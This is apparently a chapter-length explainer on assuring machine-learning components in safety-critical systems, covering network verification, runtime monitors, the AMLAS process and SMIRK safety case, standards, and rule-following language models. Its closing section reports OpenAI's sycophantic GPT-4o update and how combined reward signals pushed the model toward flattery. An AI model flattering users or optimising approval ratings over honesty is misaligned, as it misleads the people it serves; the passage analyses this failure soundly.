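Engineers can find some of a model's errors without any labels. If they know that a traffic light is never red and green at once, they know that any output that reports both must be wrong. A person wrote down this property, so gaps in the data and labellers' habits don't affect it. For some networks, engineers can also prove that a property holds for every input in a range, which testing cannot do. Both methods work only for properties that somebody can write down.

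### How a solver checks a network

In *neural-network verification*, engineers give a solver a trained network, a condition on its input and one on its output. The input condition defines a region, such as all values between two limits. The solver searches that region for an input whose output breaks the output condition. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

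A toy network shows the steps. Its input x is a car's position in its lane, from −1 metre (left of centre) to 1 metre (right of centre), and its output y should be the distance from the centre:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Many real networks consist largely of units like a and b, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1. The solver works out bounds for each unit. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it ignores the fact that a and b are never positive together. The solver therefore splits the region at 0. On the right half b is 0 and on the left half a is 0, so y is at most 1 on both. The two halves cover the whole region, which completes the proof. If the property were instead that y never exceeds 0.9, the solver could return x = 1 as a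 counterexample.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools still work by bounding and splitting. They use tighter bounds than these and run on graphics processors. Good bounds matter because a network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, too many to examine one by one.

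### A favourable case

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and gives a score to each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system follows the advice with the lowest score. Engineers might require that "no conflict" never gets the lowest score when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. They can express these conditions as ranges of the input numbers.

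The competition used ten properties. The organisers applied four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 questions. Three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. When researchers first posed these questions, answering them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

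ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify because it has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. Engineers also trained the networks to reproduce an existing table of scores, which gives the intended advice across the whole range of situations. The stop-sign detector has neither advantage. Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and no table lists which combinations show a stop sign, so engineers have only the labels on a sample of photographs.

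### What verifiers can do with images

The 2026 competition had 3,373 questions in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. We can infer little from the 94% about how many of a car maker's questions the tool would settle, because the people who propose the competition's questions choose how hard they are. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 questions in a set that included many deliberately hard ones about image classifiers.

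Most verification questions about images concern small changes to a given picture. One set covers three networks that recognise German traffic signs. For each network and each of three images, the question is whether the classification stays correct when no pixel value changes by more than ε, for five values of ε from 1 to 15. Even at ε = 1, a single proof for a 64-by-64 image covers up to 3¹²²⁸⁸ different images. But snow on a sign changes many pixels by much more than 15, so these proofs do not cover it. Another set defines the change as a movement of the camera, with an example distance of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond.

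These questions still depend on labels, because the correct classification of the original image usually comes from the dataset. If the labellers marked a faded stop sign "no stop sign", a solver might prove that the detector misses this sign under every small change to the image, and the proof would count as a success.

Some researchers replace pixels with quantities that engineers can specify. They train a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. The solver then checks the two networks together to determine whether, for every distance in a range, the estimate made from the generated picture stays close to the requested distance. The input region again has only five dimensions. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such questions, 12 of them with counterexamples. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce.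 Because the generator also learned from data, it may never produce the snow-covered vehicle missing from its training pictures.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the competition's winner, which had one such case. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The competition has no equivalent check for proofs, though the organisers eventually want tools to supply proofs that another program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them.

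### Accurate models that break known requirements

Engineers often know requirements before they collect any data but don't use them in training. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe six video models that draw boxes around road users and traffic lights and attach any of 41 labels to each box. People had written 243 logical requirements on which labels may occur together. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once, and it can't move. Each model scores every label between 0 and 1 and returns those above a threshold. Whatever the threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one requirement. One model labelled a light as red and, one frame later, as both red and green.

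If the requirements are right, at least 89% of the predictions contained an error, and finding this out required no labels. But predictions can meet the requirements and still be wrong. For example, a model that calls every traffic light red never breaks the rule about colours.

The training labels also broke some of the requirements, such as the rule that a vehicle can't be both approaching and driving away. The developers could have found some of the differences between t and r with little effort by checking the labels against the 243 requirements before training.

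In a second experiment, Giunchiglia and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a British health study with around 500,000 participants. They trained separate models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period can't be lower than the risk over a shorter one. Predictions from logistic regression and random forests broke this rule at least once for about 20% of patients, while those from neural networks and XGBoost did so for more than 99%. The random forests had the fewest violations but the lowest test score at five years, so choosing the model with the best score would have ruled them out. Many of the violations may have been tiny, and the researchers think the direct harm in this example is probably limited.

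Developers can design a model so that it cannot break the rule. Instead of ten separate risks, it can predict for each year n the probability qₙ that someone who doesn't yet have diabetes develops it during that year. The risk over n years is then

Rₙ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Each additional factor is between 0 and 1, so the product can't grow and Rₙ can't fall. If q₁ is 1% and q₂ is 2%, the risk is 1% over one year and 2.98% over two. Rₙ can't fall however bad the training data are, though the risk values may be wrong.

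A weaker method is to add a penalty to the loss function, such as the product of the scores for "red" and "green". This discourages contradictions in training but doesn't rule them out in use. Developers can also correct the output afterwards. Suppose "red" scores 0.6 and "green" scores 0.7. A program that keeps the label with the higher score gives a consistent answer, but if the light is red, the car drives through it. The requirement implies that one label is wrong but doesn't determine which. Engineers might decide to keep "red" here, because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite work in which building requirements into models also improved their performance.

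### The specification bottleneck

The requirements in these experiments relate outputs to one another, not to what is in front of the camera. Engineers can prove that a detector never reports two colours for one traffic light, but they cannot prove that it reports every stop sign, because nobody can define a stop sign or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider "specification bottleneck". Proofs, tests and monitors all need precise criteria, but safety requirements are scattered across regulations, accident reports, operating procedures and what experts take for granted. For example, "Maintain a safe distance" means little until someone specifies the driving context and the allowed assumptions about the car's surroundings.

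Large language models can draft formal specifications from such material. One system, TARGET, translates traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result and builds test scenarios from it. But a generated formula can be well formed and still misstate its source, for instance by leaving out an exception. Suppose the rule is to stop before the line at a stop sign unless a police officer waves the car on, and the language model produces this:

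*Whenever the detector reports a stop sign, the car's speed later reaches 0.*

A car satisfies this formula even if it stops in the middle of the junction. It also satisfies the formula if the detector never reports anything, so a solver could return a valid proof for a car that runs every stop sign. The formula leaves out the police officer as well. Zheng and colleagues want people and independent tools to check every such draft. A consistency check would pass this one because it contains no contradiction. The engineers would do better to apply the formula to recordings of cars that broke the rule and see whether it counts them as violations.

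Zheng and colleagues would concentrate proofs on the parts of a system where engineers can state what is correct. For example, researchers have verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle it controls. Such a proof is closer to the requirement than a proof about pixels because it concerns what the car does on the road. But it has to assume that the controller receives correct information about obstacles. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the controller may respond correctly to the obstacles reported to it and still fail to brake for the pedestrian.

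### Restricting when the system relies on the component

If engineers can't show that a detector works everywhere, they can limit where the car uses it. The *operational design domain* is the stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, define this domain for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, failing to detect an object, and trace the events that could lead to it or follow from it. From these they list conditions such as light, rain, fog and speed, and divide them into measurable ranges. They then refine the limits with rules that a program learns from simulated drives.

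As printed, some of these rules conflict. In dry weather with moderate visibility, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h within its operating limits and another puts it outside them. Another pair of rules allows such a car to operate in heavy rain if visibility is at most 2,615 metres, but not if visibility is better. These rules came from data, much like the detector's behaviour, but a reviewer can find faults in the rules by reading them.

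Engineers can also place simple checks around the component while it runs. A plausibility filter can reject the detection of a pedestrian four metres tall, or flag a stop sign that vanishes from one frame to the next. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the learned controller and switches control to a simpler, verified one if a safety condition fails, though the simpler controller may be able to do little more than brake. A *shield* intervenes less drastically, by blocking or changing individual actions.

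Suppose the car can brake at a steady 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the monitor can start braking when an obstacle comes within 40 metres, plus a margin for delay. Engineers can prove that the car will then stop in time if the measured distance is right. The guarantee therefore depends on how the distance is measured. The parking system's emergency brake acts only when the learned detector reports an obstacle, so it can't help with a pedestrian the detector misses. A radar could measure the distance independently of the detector, but it would not recognise a stop sign at an empty junction.

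A monitor can also trigger the fallback when an image looks unlike the training data. Suppose 1 image in 100 contains a stop sign and the detector misses 1% of these. The monitor flags 90% of the missed signs and 1% of all other images. In a million images, it flags 90 of the 100 misses and about 10,000 other images, which is more than 100 needless alarms for each useful one. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce the alarms but let more misses through. Zheng and colleagues point out that thresholds set by testing provide empirical evidence rather than formal guarantees, even when the monitor's logic has been proved correct.

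### Two detectors with the same gap

The makers might install a second detector and have the car stop if either one reports a sign. If each misses 1% of signs and their misses are independent, both miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of signs. But suppose the makers trained both on the same photographs, which contain no bleached signs, and half of each detector's misses are bleached signs that both overlook. Those bleached signs alone make up 0.5% of all signs. The detectors' other misses, if independent, overlap on only about 0.0025% of signs.

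| Arrangement | Signs missed in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 |
| Two detectors, independent misses | 10 |
| Two detectors, half of the misses shared | about 503 |
| One detector and a map that lacks 5% of signs, independent misses | 50 |

With the shared gap, the pair misses about 50 times as many signs as the independence calculation predicts. A third detector trained on the same photographs would still leave about 500 misses. The map does much better, although it is five times less reliable than the second detector, because faded signs are still on it. However, the map's misses would have to be independent of the detector's, and they might not be if the map and the photographs were both older than the newest signs.

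A test may not reveal the shared misses. If the test photographs also contain no bleached signs, the two detectors will appear to fail almost independently. Redundancy can also increase needless stops. If each detector gives a false alarm at 1% of junctions without a sign, and the false alarms are independent, the car stops needlessly at almost 2% of those junctions.

### Whether containment cancels the benefit

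Banks and Ashmore's warning that containment could cancel the benefits of machine learning applies well to the stop-sign detector. If engineers could write a conventional program that recognised every sign the detector missed, they would hardly need the detector. A monitor that can't recognise signs and reacts to unfamiliar images instead would make the car brake needlessly so often that people wouldn't want to ride in it.

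The warning is less convincing where recognising danger is easier than doing the task well. Finding a route through a crowded car park is difficult, but at walking pace the fallback only has to stop the car if something is too close. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a much more capable fallback, which engineers also have to verify.

The benefit also depends on how often the fallback takes over. Suppose automatic parking saves a driver 5 minutes per trip, but every fallback leaves the car standing until an attendant moves it, which adds 20 minutes. The system saves time overall if this happens on fewer than one trip in four. The operator can measure the rate in trials, but may then be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive so the car stops less often.

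## The complete assurance argument

Checks on data, tests, proofs and operating limits each support part of the claim that a car with a learned detector will stop at stop signs. To justify the whole claim, engineers have to show that the parts fit together. A good test result is of little use if the requirement was too weak to let the car brake in time, or if the car's computer runs a different version of the model from the one tested.

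### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the process behind the stop-sign detector's three safety requirements, covers a learned component from its first requirements to its operation in a finished system. For each of its six stages, Paterson and colleagues provide an *argument pattern*, a diagram of claims, evidence, context and assumptions with blanks for developers to fill in.

1. *Scoping.* Developers decide which of the car's safety requirements fall to the detector. The top claim of the case is that the detector satisfies these requirements in a defined environment.
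2. *Requirements.* They translate the requirements into measurable ones for the model. They then have to support two claims: that the model meets the measurable requirements, and that these preserve the intent of the originals.
3. *Data.* They argue that their data requirements make a suitable model possible and that the data meet them.
4. *Learning.* They keep a log of their decisions and the reasons for them. In the worked example, they start from a network used in an autonomous truck, train many candidates, and choose one with a good trade-off between missed signs and false detections.
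5. *Verification.* People who did not develop the model test it on separate data that deliberately include many hard cases. They may add proofs. In the example, they increase artificial fog until the model fails, then compare that level with the fog expected on the road.
6. *Deployment.* The car's computer needs a compressed model with less precise weights, so engineers repeat the tests on that version. They also plan how to detect violated assumptions during operation.

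Developers often have to go back to an earlier stage. If the model fails in fog, they may need more foggy images or a different requirement. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify tissue correctly but mark too little of it on the map. The original analysis had missed this hazard, which was discovered when the system was used in clinics, and the developers had to return to the first stage.

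The scoping pattern contains an explicit assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component, and AMLAS does not test this assumption. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn developers not to use AMLAS in isolation. The acceptable level of risk, for example, has to come from regulations, experts or comparison with an existing system.

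Many claims in the patterns state that something is "sufficient" or "appropriate". Developers can see from the patterns where they need a justification, but not what would make it adequate. Paterson and colleagues list precise metrics, the justification of data properties and the design of monitors among the open questions.

### The argument as premises

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the aim for a learned component as a contract. In the notation used for the detector, it says that for every input x,

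A(x) ⇒ G(x, h(x))

Here A(x) means that x satisfies the assumptions about operating conditions, and G(x, h(x)) means that the model's output for x is acceptable. Nobody can prove this for every image of a road. Burton therefore replaces it with a probability:

Pr[ G(X, h(X)) | A(X) ] ≥ a

The number a is the lowest acceptable success rate. Developers must infer even this weaker statement from evidence, because they never know the exact distribution of inputs in operation.

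A safe detector in a safe car requires more than this inequality. The complete argument has six premises:

| Premise | Kind of support | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system requirements are right | Judgement, informed by accident data | A hazard that nobody identified |
| The component requirements suffice, given the rest of the system | Deduction from measured facts about speed, brakes and sensors | All permitted misses fall on one sign |
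| The data carry the requirements | Judgement about coverage; statistics from relabelled samples | Labellers share a habit that contradicts the requirement |
| Training produced a suitable model | Judgement about the design; statistics from internal tests | The model uses a shortcut that also works on the internal test data |
| Tests and proofs support the claim | Statistics for tests; deduction for proved properties | The test labels or images share a fault with the training data |
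| Operation stays within the assumptions | Judgement before release; statistics from monitoring afterwards | Conditions change in a way the monitor cannot detect |

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to it. Even deductive steps have defeaters, because any error in the premises can carry over to the conclusion. For example, engineers can calculate correctly that a car needs 40 metres to stop, but if they assumed good brakes, the result is wrong for a car with worn ones.

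The assurance argument needs premises about data and training because real tests barely cover some situations the model will face. Evidence about data and training can give developers other reasons to believe that the model will handle those situations, and it helps them identify what the tests should include. If testers had enough independent inputs from operation, correct labels and a fixed model, they could estimate its failure rate without knowing how it was trained, but real tests fall short of this.

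*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional safety cases as mainly deductive. Engineers divide a claim about the system into claims about its parts and support these with design checks, tests and proofs. Lee and colleagues expect cases for AI to rely more on statistics and comparison, partly because traditional cases depend on systems that give the same output for the same input. A stop-sign detector with fixed weights usually meets that condition, but the deductive argument still weakens because no specification determines which of the detector's outputs are right.

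### A published case: SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents a complete safety case that follows AMLAS, with the software and data open to inspection. SMIRK makes a simulated car brake for pedestrians. The car's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it detects one, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A learned anomaly detector then compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the pedestrian. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object looks unlike the training data, so SMIRK rejects it. A few hand-written rules also reject impossible objects, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If all the checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

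The developers identified two hazards: failing to detect a pedestrian, and *ghost braking*, which means braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. They limited the operating conditions to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The generated data includes 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. The figures in the development data were a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in business clothes. A separate team used a businesswoman, a boy and a male road worker for verification, which tested the detector on figures that were not in the development data.

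The verification results for four of the requirements were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as written; at most 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

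The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 centimetres, within the 50-centimetre limit. In system tests, the slowest detection took 51.6 milliseconds, fast enough to process the required 10 images per second.

SMIRK's detector alone failed the limit on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector brought them within the limit, and the verification team concluded that the component met all its requirements. But the written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, while the results table allows 3%. SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, which meets only the limit in the table. One of the two limits may be a misprint, but a reader of the safety case can't tell which.

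The anomaly detector also caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. The published breakdown shows that 2,546 of these (92%) were of the road worker, whose misses rose from 54 to 2,600. The businesswoman's misses rose only from 74 to 87. The problem is easy to overlook because the results list the road worker under "males" and the discussion concentrates on children.

Each figure went through the same scenarios, so there should be about 29,000 images of the road worker within 50 metres. The anomaly detector's extra misses alone are about 9% of these. SMIRK therefore appears to exceed its 7% limit for road workers, although it meets the limit for pedestrians on average. The consequences could be worse than the percentage suggests, because once SMIRK rejects an object in a single frame, it keeps rejecting it.

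The cause may partly be the requirement that the component reject false positive input "that does not resemble the training data", since a pedestrian may also look unlike the training data. The anomaly detector probably reacted to the road worker's clothes. The development images contained no road worker, and the detector had no other information about which unfamiliar objects were people.

The system tests did not expose this problem. SMIRK braked in four scenarios with the road worker and in slightly varied repeats of all four. Even if the eight tests were independent, passing them all would rule out only failure rates above about 31%.

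The developers reduced 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian test conditions to 25 scenarios and reported that these covered every pair of conditions. This is impossible, because the six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs, and each scenario tests only one of them. Only one scenario had a pedestrian moving straight towards the car. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran at 3 m/s. The car started at 16 m/s and hit her at 15.99 m/s. SMIRK reportedly began to brake at once, but a car that brakes at 5 m/s² would have slowed to just under 10 m/s before the collision. The paper does not explain the difference.

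A second scenario also ended in a collision, at 3.11 m/s. Both tests count as successful because the requirement was to begin emergency braking when a collision is imminent, and SMIRK did so. This is a reasonable requirement for an emergency system, since some collisions are unavoidable. But a passed test shows only that the car began to brake, so an assessor also has to look at the collision speeds.

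The case leaves out darkness, bad weather, other vehicles, people who sit or lie on the road, and deliberate attacks. The simulator gave all pedestrians the same radar signature, even though the camera component has nothing to check when the radar misses someone. The developers warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also report that companies in the project were so reluctant to appear liable that the team removed most records of who contributed what.

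### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and may explain away evidence against it. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, gives her objection some support. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious dangers as a result.

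The SMIRK paper gives no evidence that bias caused its errors, and the team deserves credit for publishing the figures that reveal them. Still, a reader who wants to confirm that every requirement has a passing result will find one for each in the table, and can miss the errors. That reader would notice the road worker only by asking which people the anomaly detector rejects.

*Assurance 2.0*, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, responds to this objection by making such questions part of the case. Reviewers record them as defeaters alongside the claims they threaten. Developers must then refute each defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the remaining doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. A refutation can have its own defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the decision.

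Suppose the stop-sign detector recognises 2,995 signs in a row, and its makers claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. A reviewer adds this defeater: "The people who labelled the test skip faded signs." More images labelled by the same people can't refute it, but independent labels might. If the new labellers find faded signs that the old ones skipped, the defeater stands, and the makers have to correct the test and repeat it.

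Assurance 2.0 also asks how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim over its denial. One measure is the logarithm of a ratio:

log [ Pr(evidence | claim true) / Pr(evidence | claim false) ]

Suppose that a good detector and a detector that skips faded signs each pass the original test 90% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a pass doesn't help tell the two detectors apart. On a properly relabelled test, the good detector might still pass 90% of the time, but the bad one only 5%. The ratio is then 18, and a pass is fairly strong evidence against this fault.

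This answers part of Leveson's objection, but someone still has to think of the defeater. A team can also fill an assurance case with weak doubts that it knows how to refute. Reviewers who benefit from finding faults are more likely to look for serious ones, especially if they can inspect the raw results and run their own tests.

### Trust in the surrounding system

Traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of critical components, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024). They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned component and rely on simpler systems that guard it, preferably ones that engineers can assure by conventional means.

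AMLAS can accommodate some of this, because Hawkins and colleagues allow a conventional backup to reduce what the assurance case has to show about the learned component. But the backup has to address the same hazard, so a radar can't serve as the backup for the stop-sign detector.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, guarded against ghost braking, but it was trained on the same development data as the pedestrian detector and made the system more likely to miss pedestrians. It also had to stay off within 10 metres because it worked badly at close range. An assurance case therefore has to examine a learned guard as carefully as the component it guards, including how often the guard makes the system fail.

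Engineers can combine the two approaches by proving that the braking controller responds correctly to a reported obstacle, using independent sensors to reduce missed obstacles, and gathering statistical evidence for whatever still depends on learning. The surrounding system then lets them justify a less strict failure rate for the detector, but they usually still have to justify one.

### Uncertainty in the argument

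Burton and Herd, whose 2023 paper distinguished the integrity of evidence from its validity, argue that developers must also assess uncertainty in the assurance argument itself. They look for it in the context that the argument asserts, the evidence, and the inference from evidence to claim.

All three apply to SMIRK. The asserted context includes a list of pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue. The evidence includes a percentage that meets the limit in the results table but not the stricter one in the written requirement. The inference goes from the three pedestrian figures used for verification to every pedestrian in the stated operating conditions. Taking another 100,000 images of the same three figures would hardly strengthen that inference.

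Even modest doubts can add up. Suppose that an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six premises and the conclusion needs them all. If she knows nothing about how the doubts are related, she can guarantee a confidence of only

1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.70

If the doubts are independent, her confidence is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. It could be as high as 95% if the premises are always true or false together, but she would need a reason to believe that.

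One objection to this calculation is that nobody can measure a 95% confidence that the hazard analysis is complete, so it may only make guesses look precise. It is still useful as a warning that six fairly convincing premises need not make a convincing case. Burton and Herd recommend combining qualitative arguments with quantitative evidence, and revising the case after deployment. This seems sensible, because statistics can support a miss rate, while reviewers can challenge specific points in a written explanation of why a list of hazards is complete.

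### What the standards demand

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires developers to provide a safety case for the whole product. It lists many topics and known pitfalls that the case must address, and calls for independent assessment and for metrics that show whether the case's claims remain true in operation. It does not prescribe a design or an acceptable accident rate. The third edition appeared in 2023.

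ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before it has a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a detector works as built but misses a child. To follow ISO/PAS 8800, developers must derive safety requirements for the AI, manage its data, analyse the causes of errors, verify and validate the result, and monitor it after release. They must then combine the results in an assurance argument.

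Aviation has been slower to produce a standard. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics, are jointly preparing a document that sets out a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. Slides from that August gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while the working group's page at EUROCAE gave 31 December 2026. If the later date holds, the standard is still a draft in October 2026.

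A company can follow a standard and still have to decide most of the difficult questions itself. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how many photographs of snow-covered signs are enough, and UL 4600 doesn't specify when a defeater is too weak to matter. The standards list what reviewers should find in the assurance case, but reviewers still have to judge whether the case is convincing.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an outside assessment of the field by the US National Academies, contrasts machine-learning research, which usually rewards good average performance on benchmarks, with safety engineering, which has to control rare and serious failures. It calls for research that brings the two disciplines together, including better methods of testing and evaluation. This suggests that the whole field shares the gaps in AMLAS and SMIRK, and that more careful documentation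 alone won't close them.

### When one model drives the car

AMLAS assumes that engineers can separate the learned component's task from the rest of the system. A *vision-language-action model* makes this harder. It takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and explanations in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes argument patterns for such models and applies them to SimLingo, which drives in a simulator.

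When a car has a separate stop-sign detector, engineers can check whether the detector reported the sign and whether the controller then braked. A single model that does both jobs need not produce that report. Engineers can compare its inputs with what the car does, so they don't have to translate a driving requirement into a score for bounding boxes. But they can't prove the controller correct on its own, and a failed test no longer shows whether the model missed the sign or detected it and chose the wrong action. An explanation from the same model doesn't settle this, because it may also be wrong.

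The required output now depends on the instruction as well as the scene. "Turn left" may be safe at an empty junction but dangerous when a cyclist is crossing. Yu and colleagues therefore provide two patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts adequate ones. Both divide the claim by driving situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

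Both patterns are necessary. A car that rejects every instruction satisfies the first claim but never takes anyone where they want to go. If only 1 instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, a car that accepts every instruction responds correctly 99.9% of the time, so a single overall score would hide its failure to reject the dangerous ones. Yu and colleagues derive the second claim by adding *safe events* to the usual hazard analysis, which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

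The work is at an early stage. The paper gives no test results for how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or accepts safe ones, and it leaves ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to later research. Its procedure for building a case is also open to a defeater, because developers search the system's documents for evidence that supports each claim at the bottom of the argument, but no step has them search for evidence that the claim is false.

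## Language models trained to follow written rules

Companies that train chatbots can write down much of what they want because people can describe a good answer in words, whereas the makers of the stop-sign detector couldn't write down which images contain a stop sign. In May 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document on how its language models should behave, and it has revised it several times since. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a new one, of about 23,000 words, in January 2026.

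These documents still leave a lot to judgement. For example, a rule against flattery doesn't settle whether kind words to a nervous beginner are flattery. Like "report every stop sign", such a rule is hard to turn into code, so developers teach the rules largely through examples and scores. These may not match the document, just as labels may not match a requirement.

### From the document to the model

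Developers start with a *base model*, which has learned to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into an assistant. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. Agreement with the Model Spec is therefore one of several influences on the model, and its effect depends on how heavily it is weighted.

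Each link in this chain can depart from the document:

| Link | How it can depart |
|---|---|
| Document to demonstrations | No example covers a rare situation, or the writers have habits that the document doesn't mention |
| Demonstrations to model | The model learns a different rule that fits the same examples |
| Document to ratings | Raters reward what they like, or what they can check quickly |
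| Document to grader | The program or model that scores responses applies a simplified version of the rule |
| Scores to model | Training finds responses that score well and break the rule |

Krentsel and colleagues explain that a learned substitute for human judgement doesn't remove the problem, because it may match every recorded human judgement and still differ from people's judgements on new cases. A company may also realise that large refunds need human approval only after its AI agent has processed the first four-figure one, so no document written before then would have contained the rule.

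Some methods use the written rules themselves in training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own responses according to written principles, then replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's comparisons between responses. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues trained OpenAI models on examples of reasoning that refers to the text of the safety rules. These methods rely less on raters who may never have read the rules, but a model still has to interpret them.

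### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged such behaviour.

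The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering response scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and user ratings have a weight of w, the flattering response wins when

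0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w, so w > 0.5.

Nobody has to change the written rule or record a false rating. Users really did like the flattering response.

The results of OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

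The user trial used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get more of them. The trial therefore had much the same weakness as a test set labelled by the people who labelled the training data. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the approval was for flattery.

OpenAI later decided that problems with a model's general behaviour could block a release even if its metrics looked good, and it began adding tests for sycophancy. The cause of the failure is less certain than the failure itself, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and its account includes no experiment that repeated the training without the thumbs-up signal.

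### Behaviour that the examples don't show

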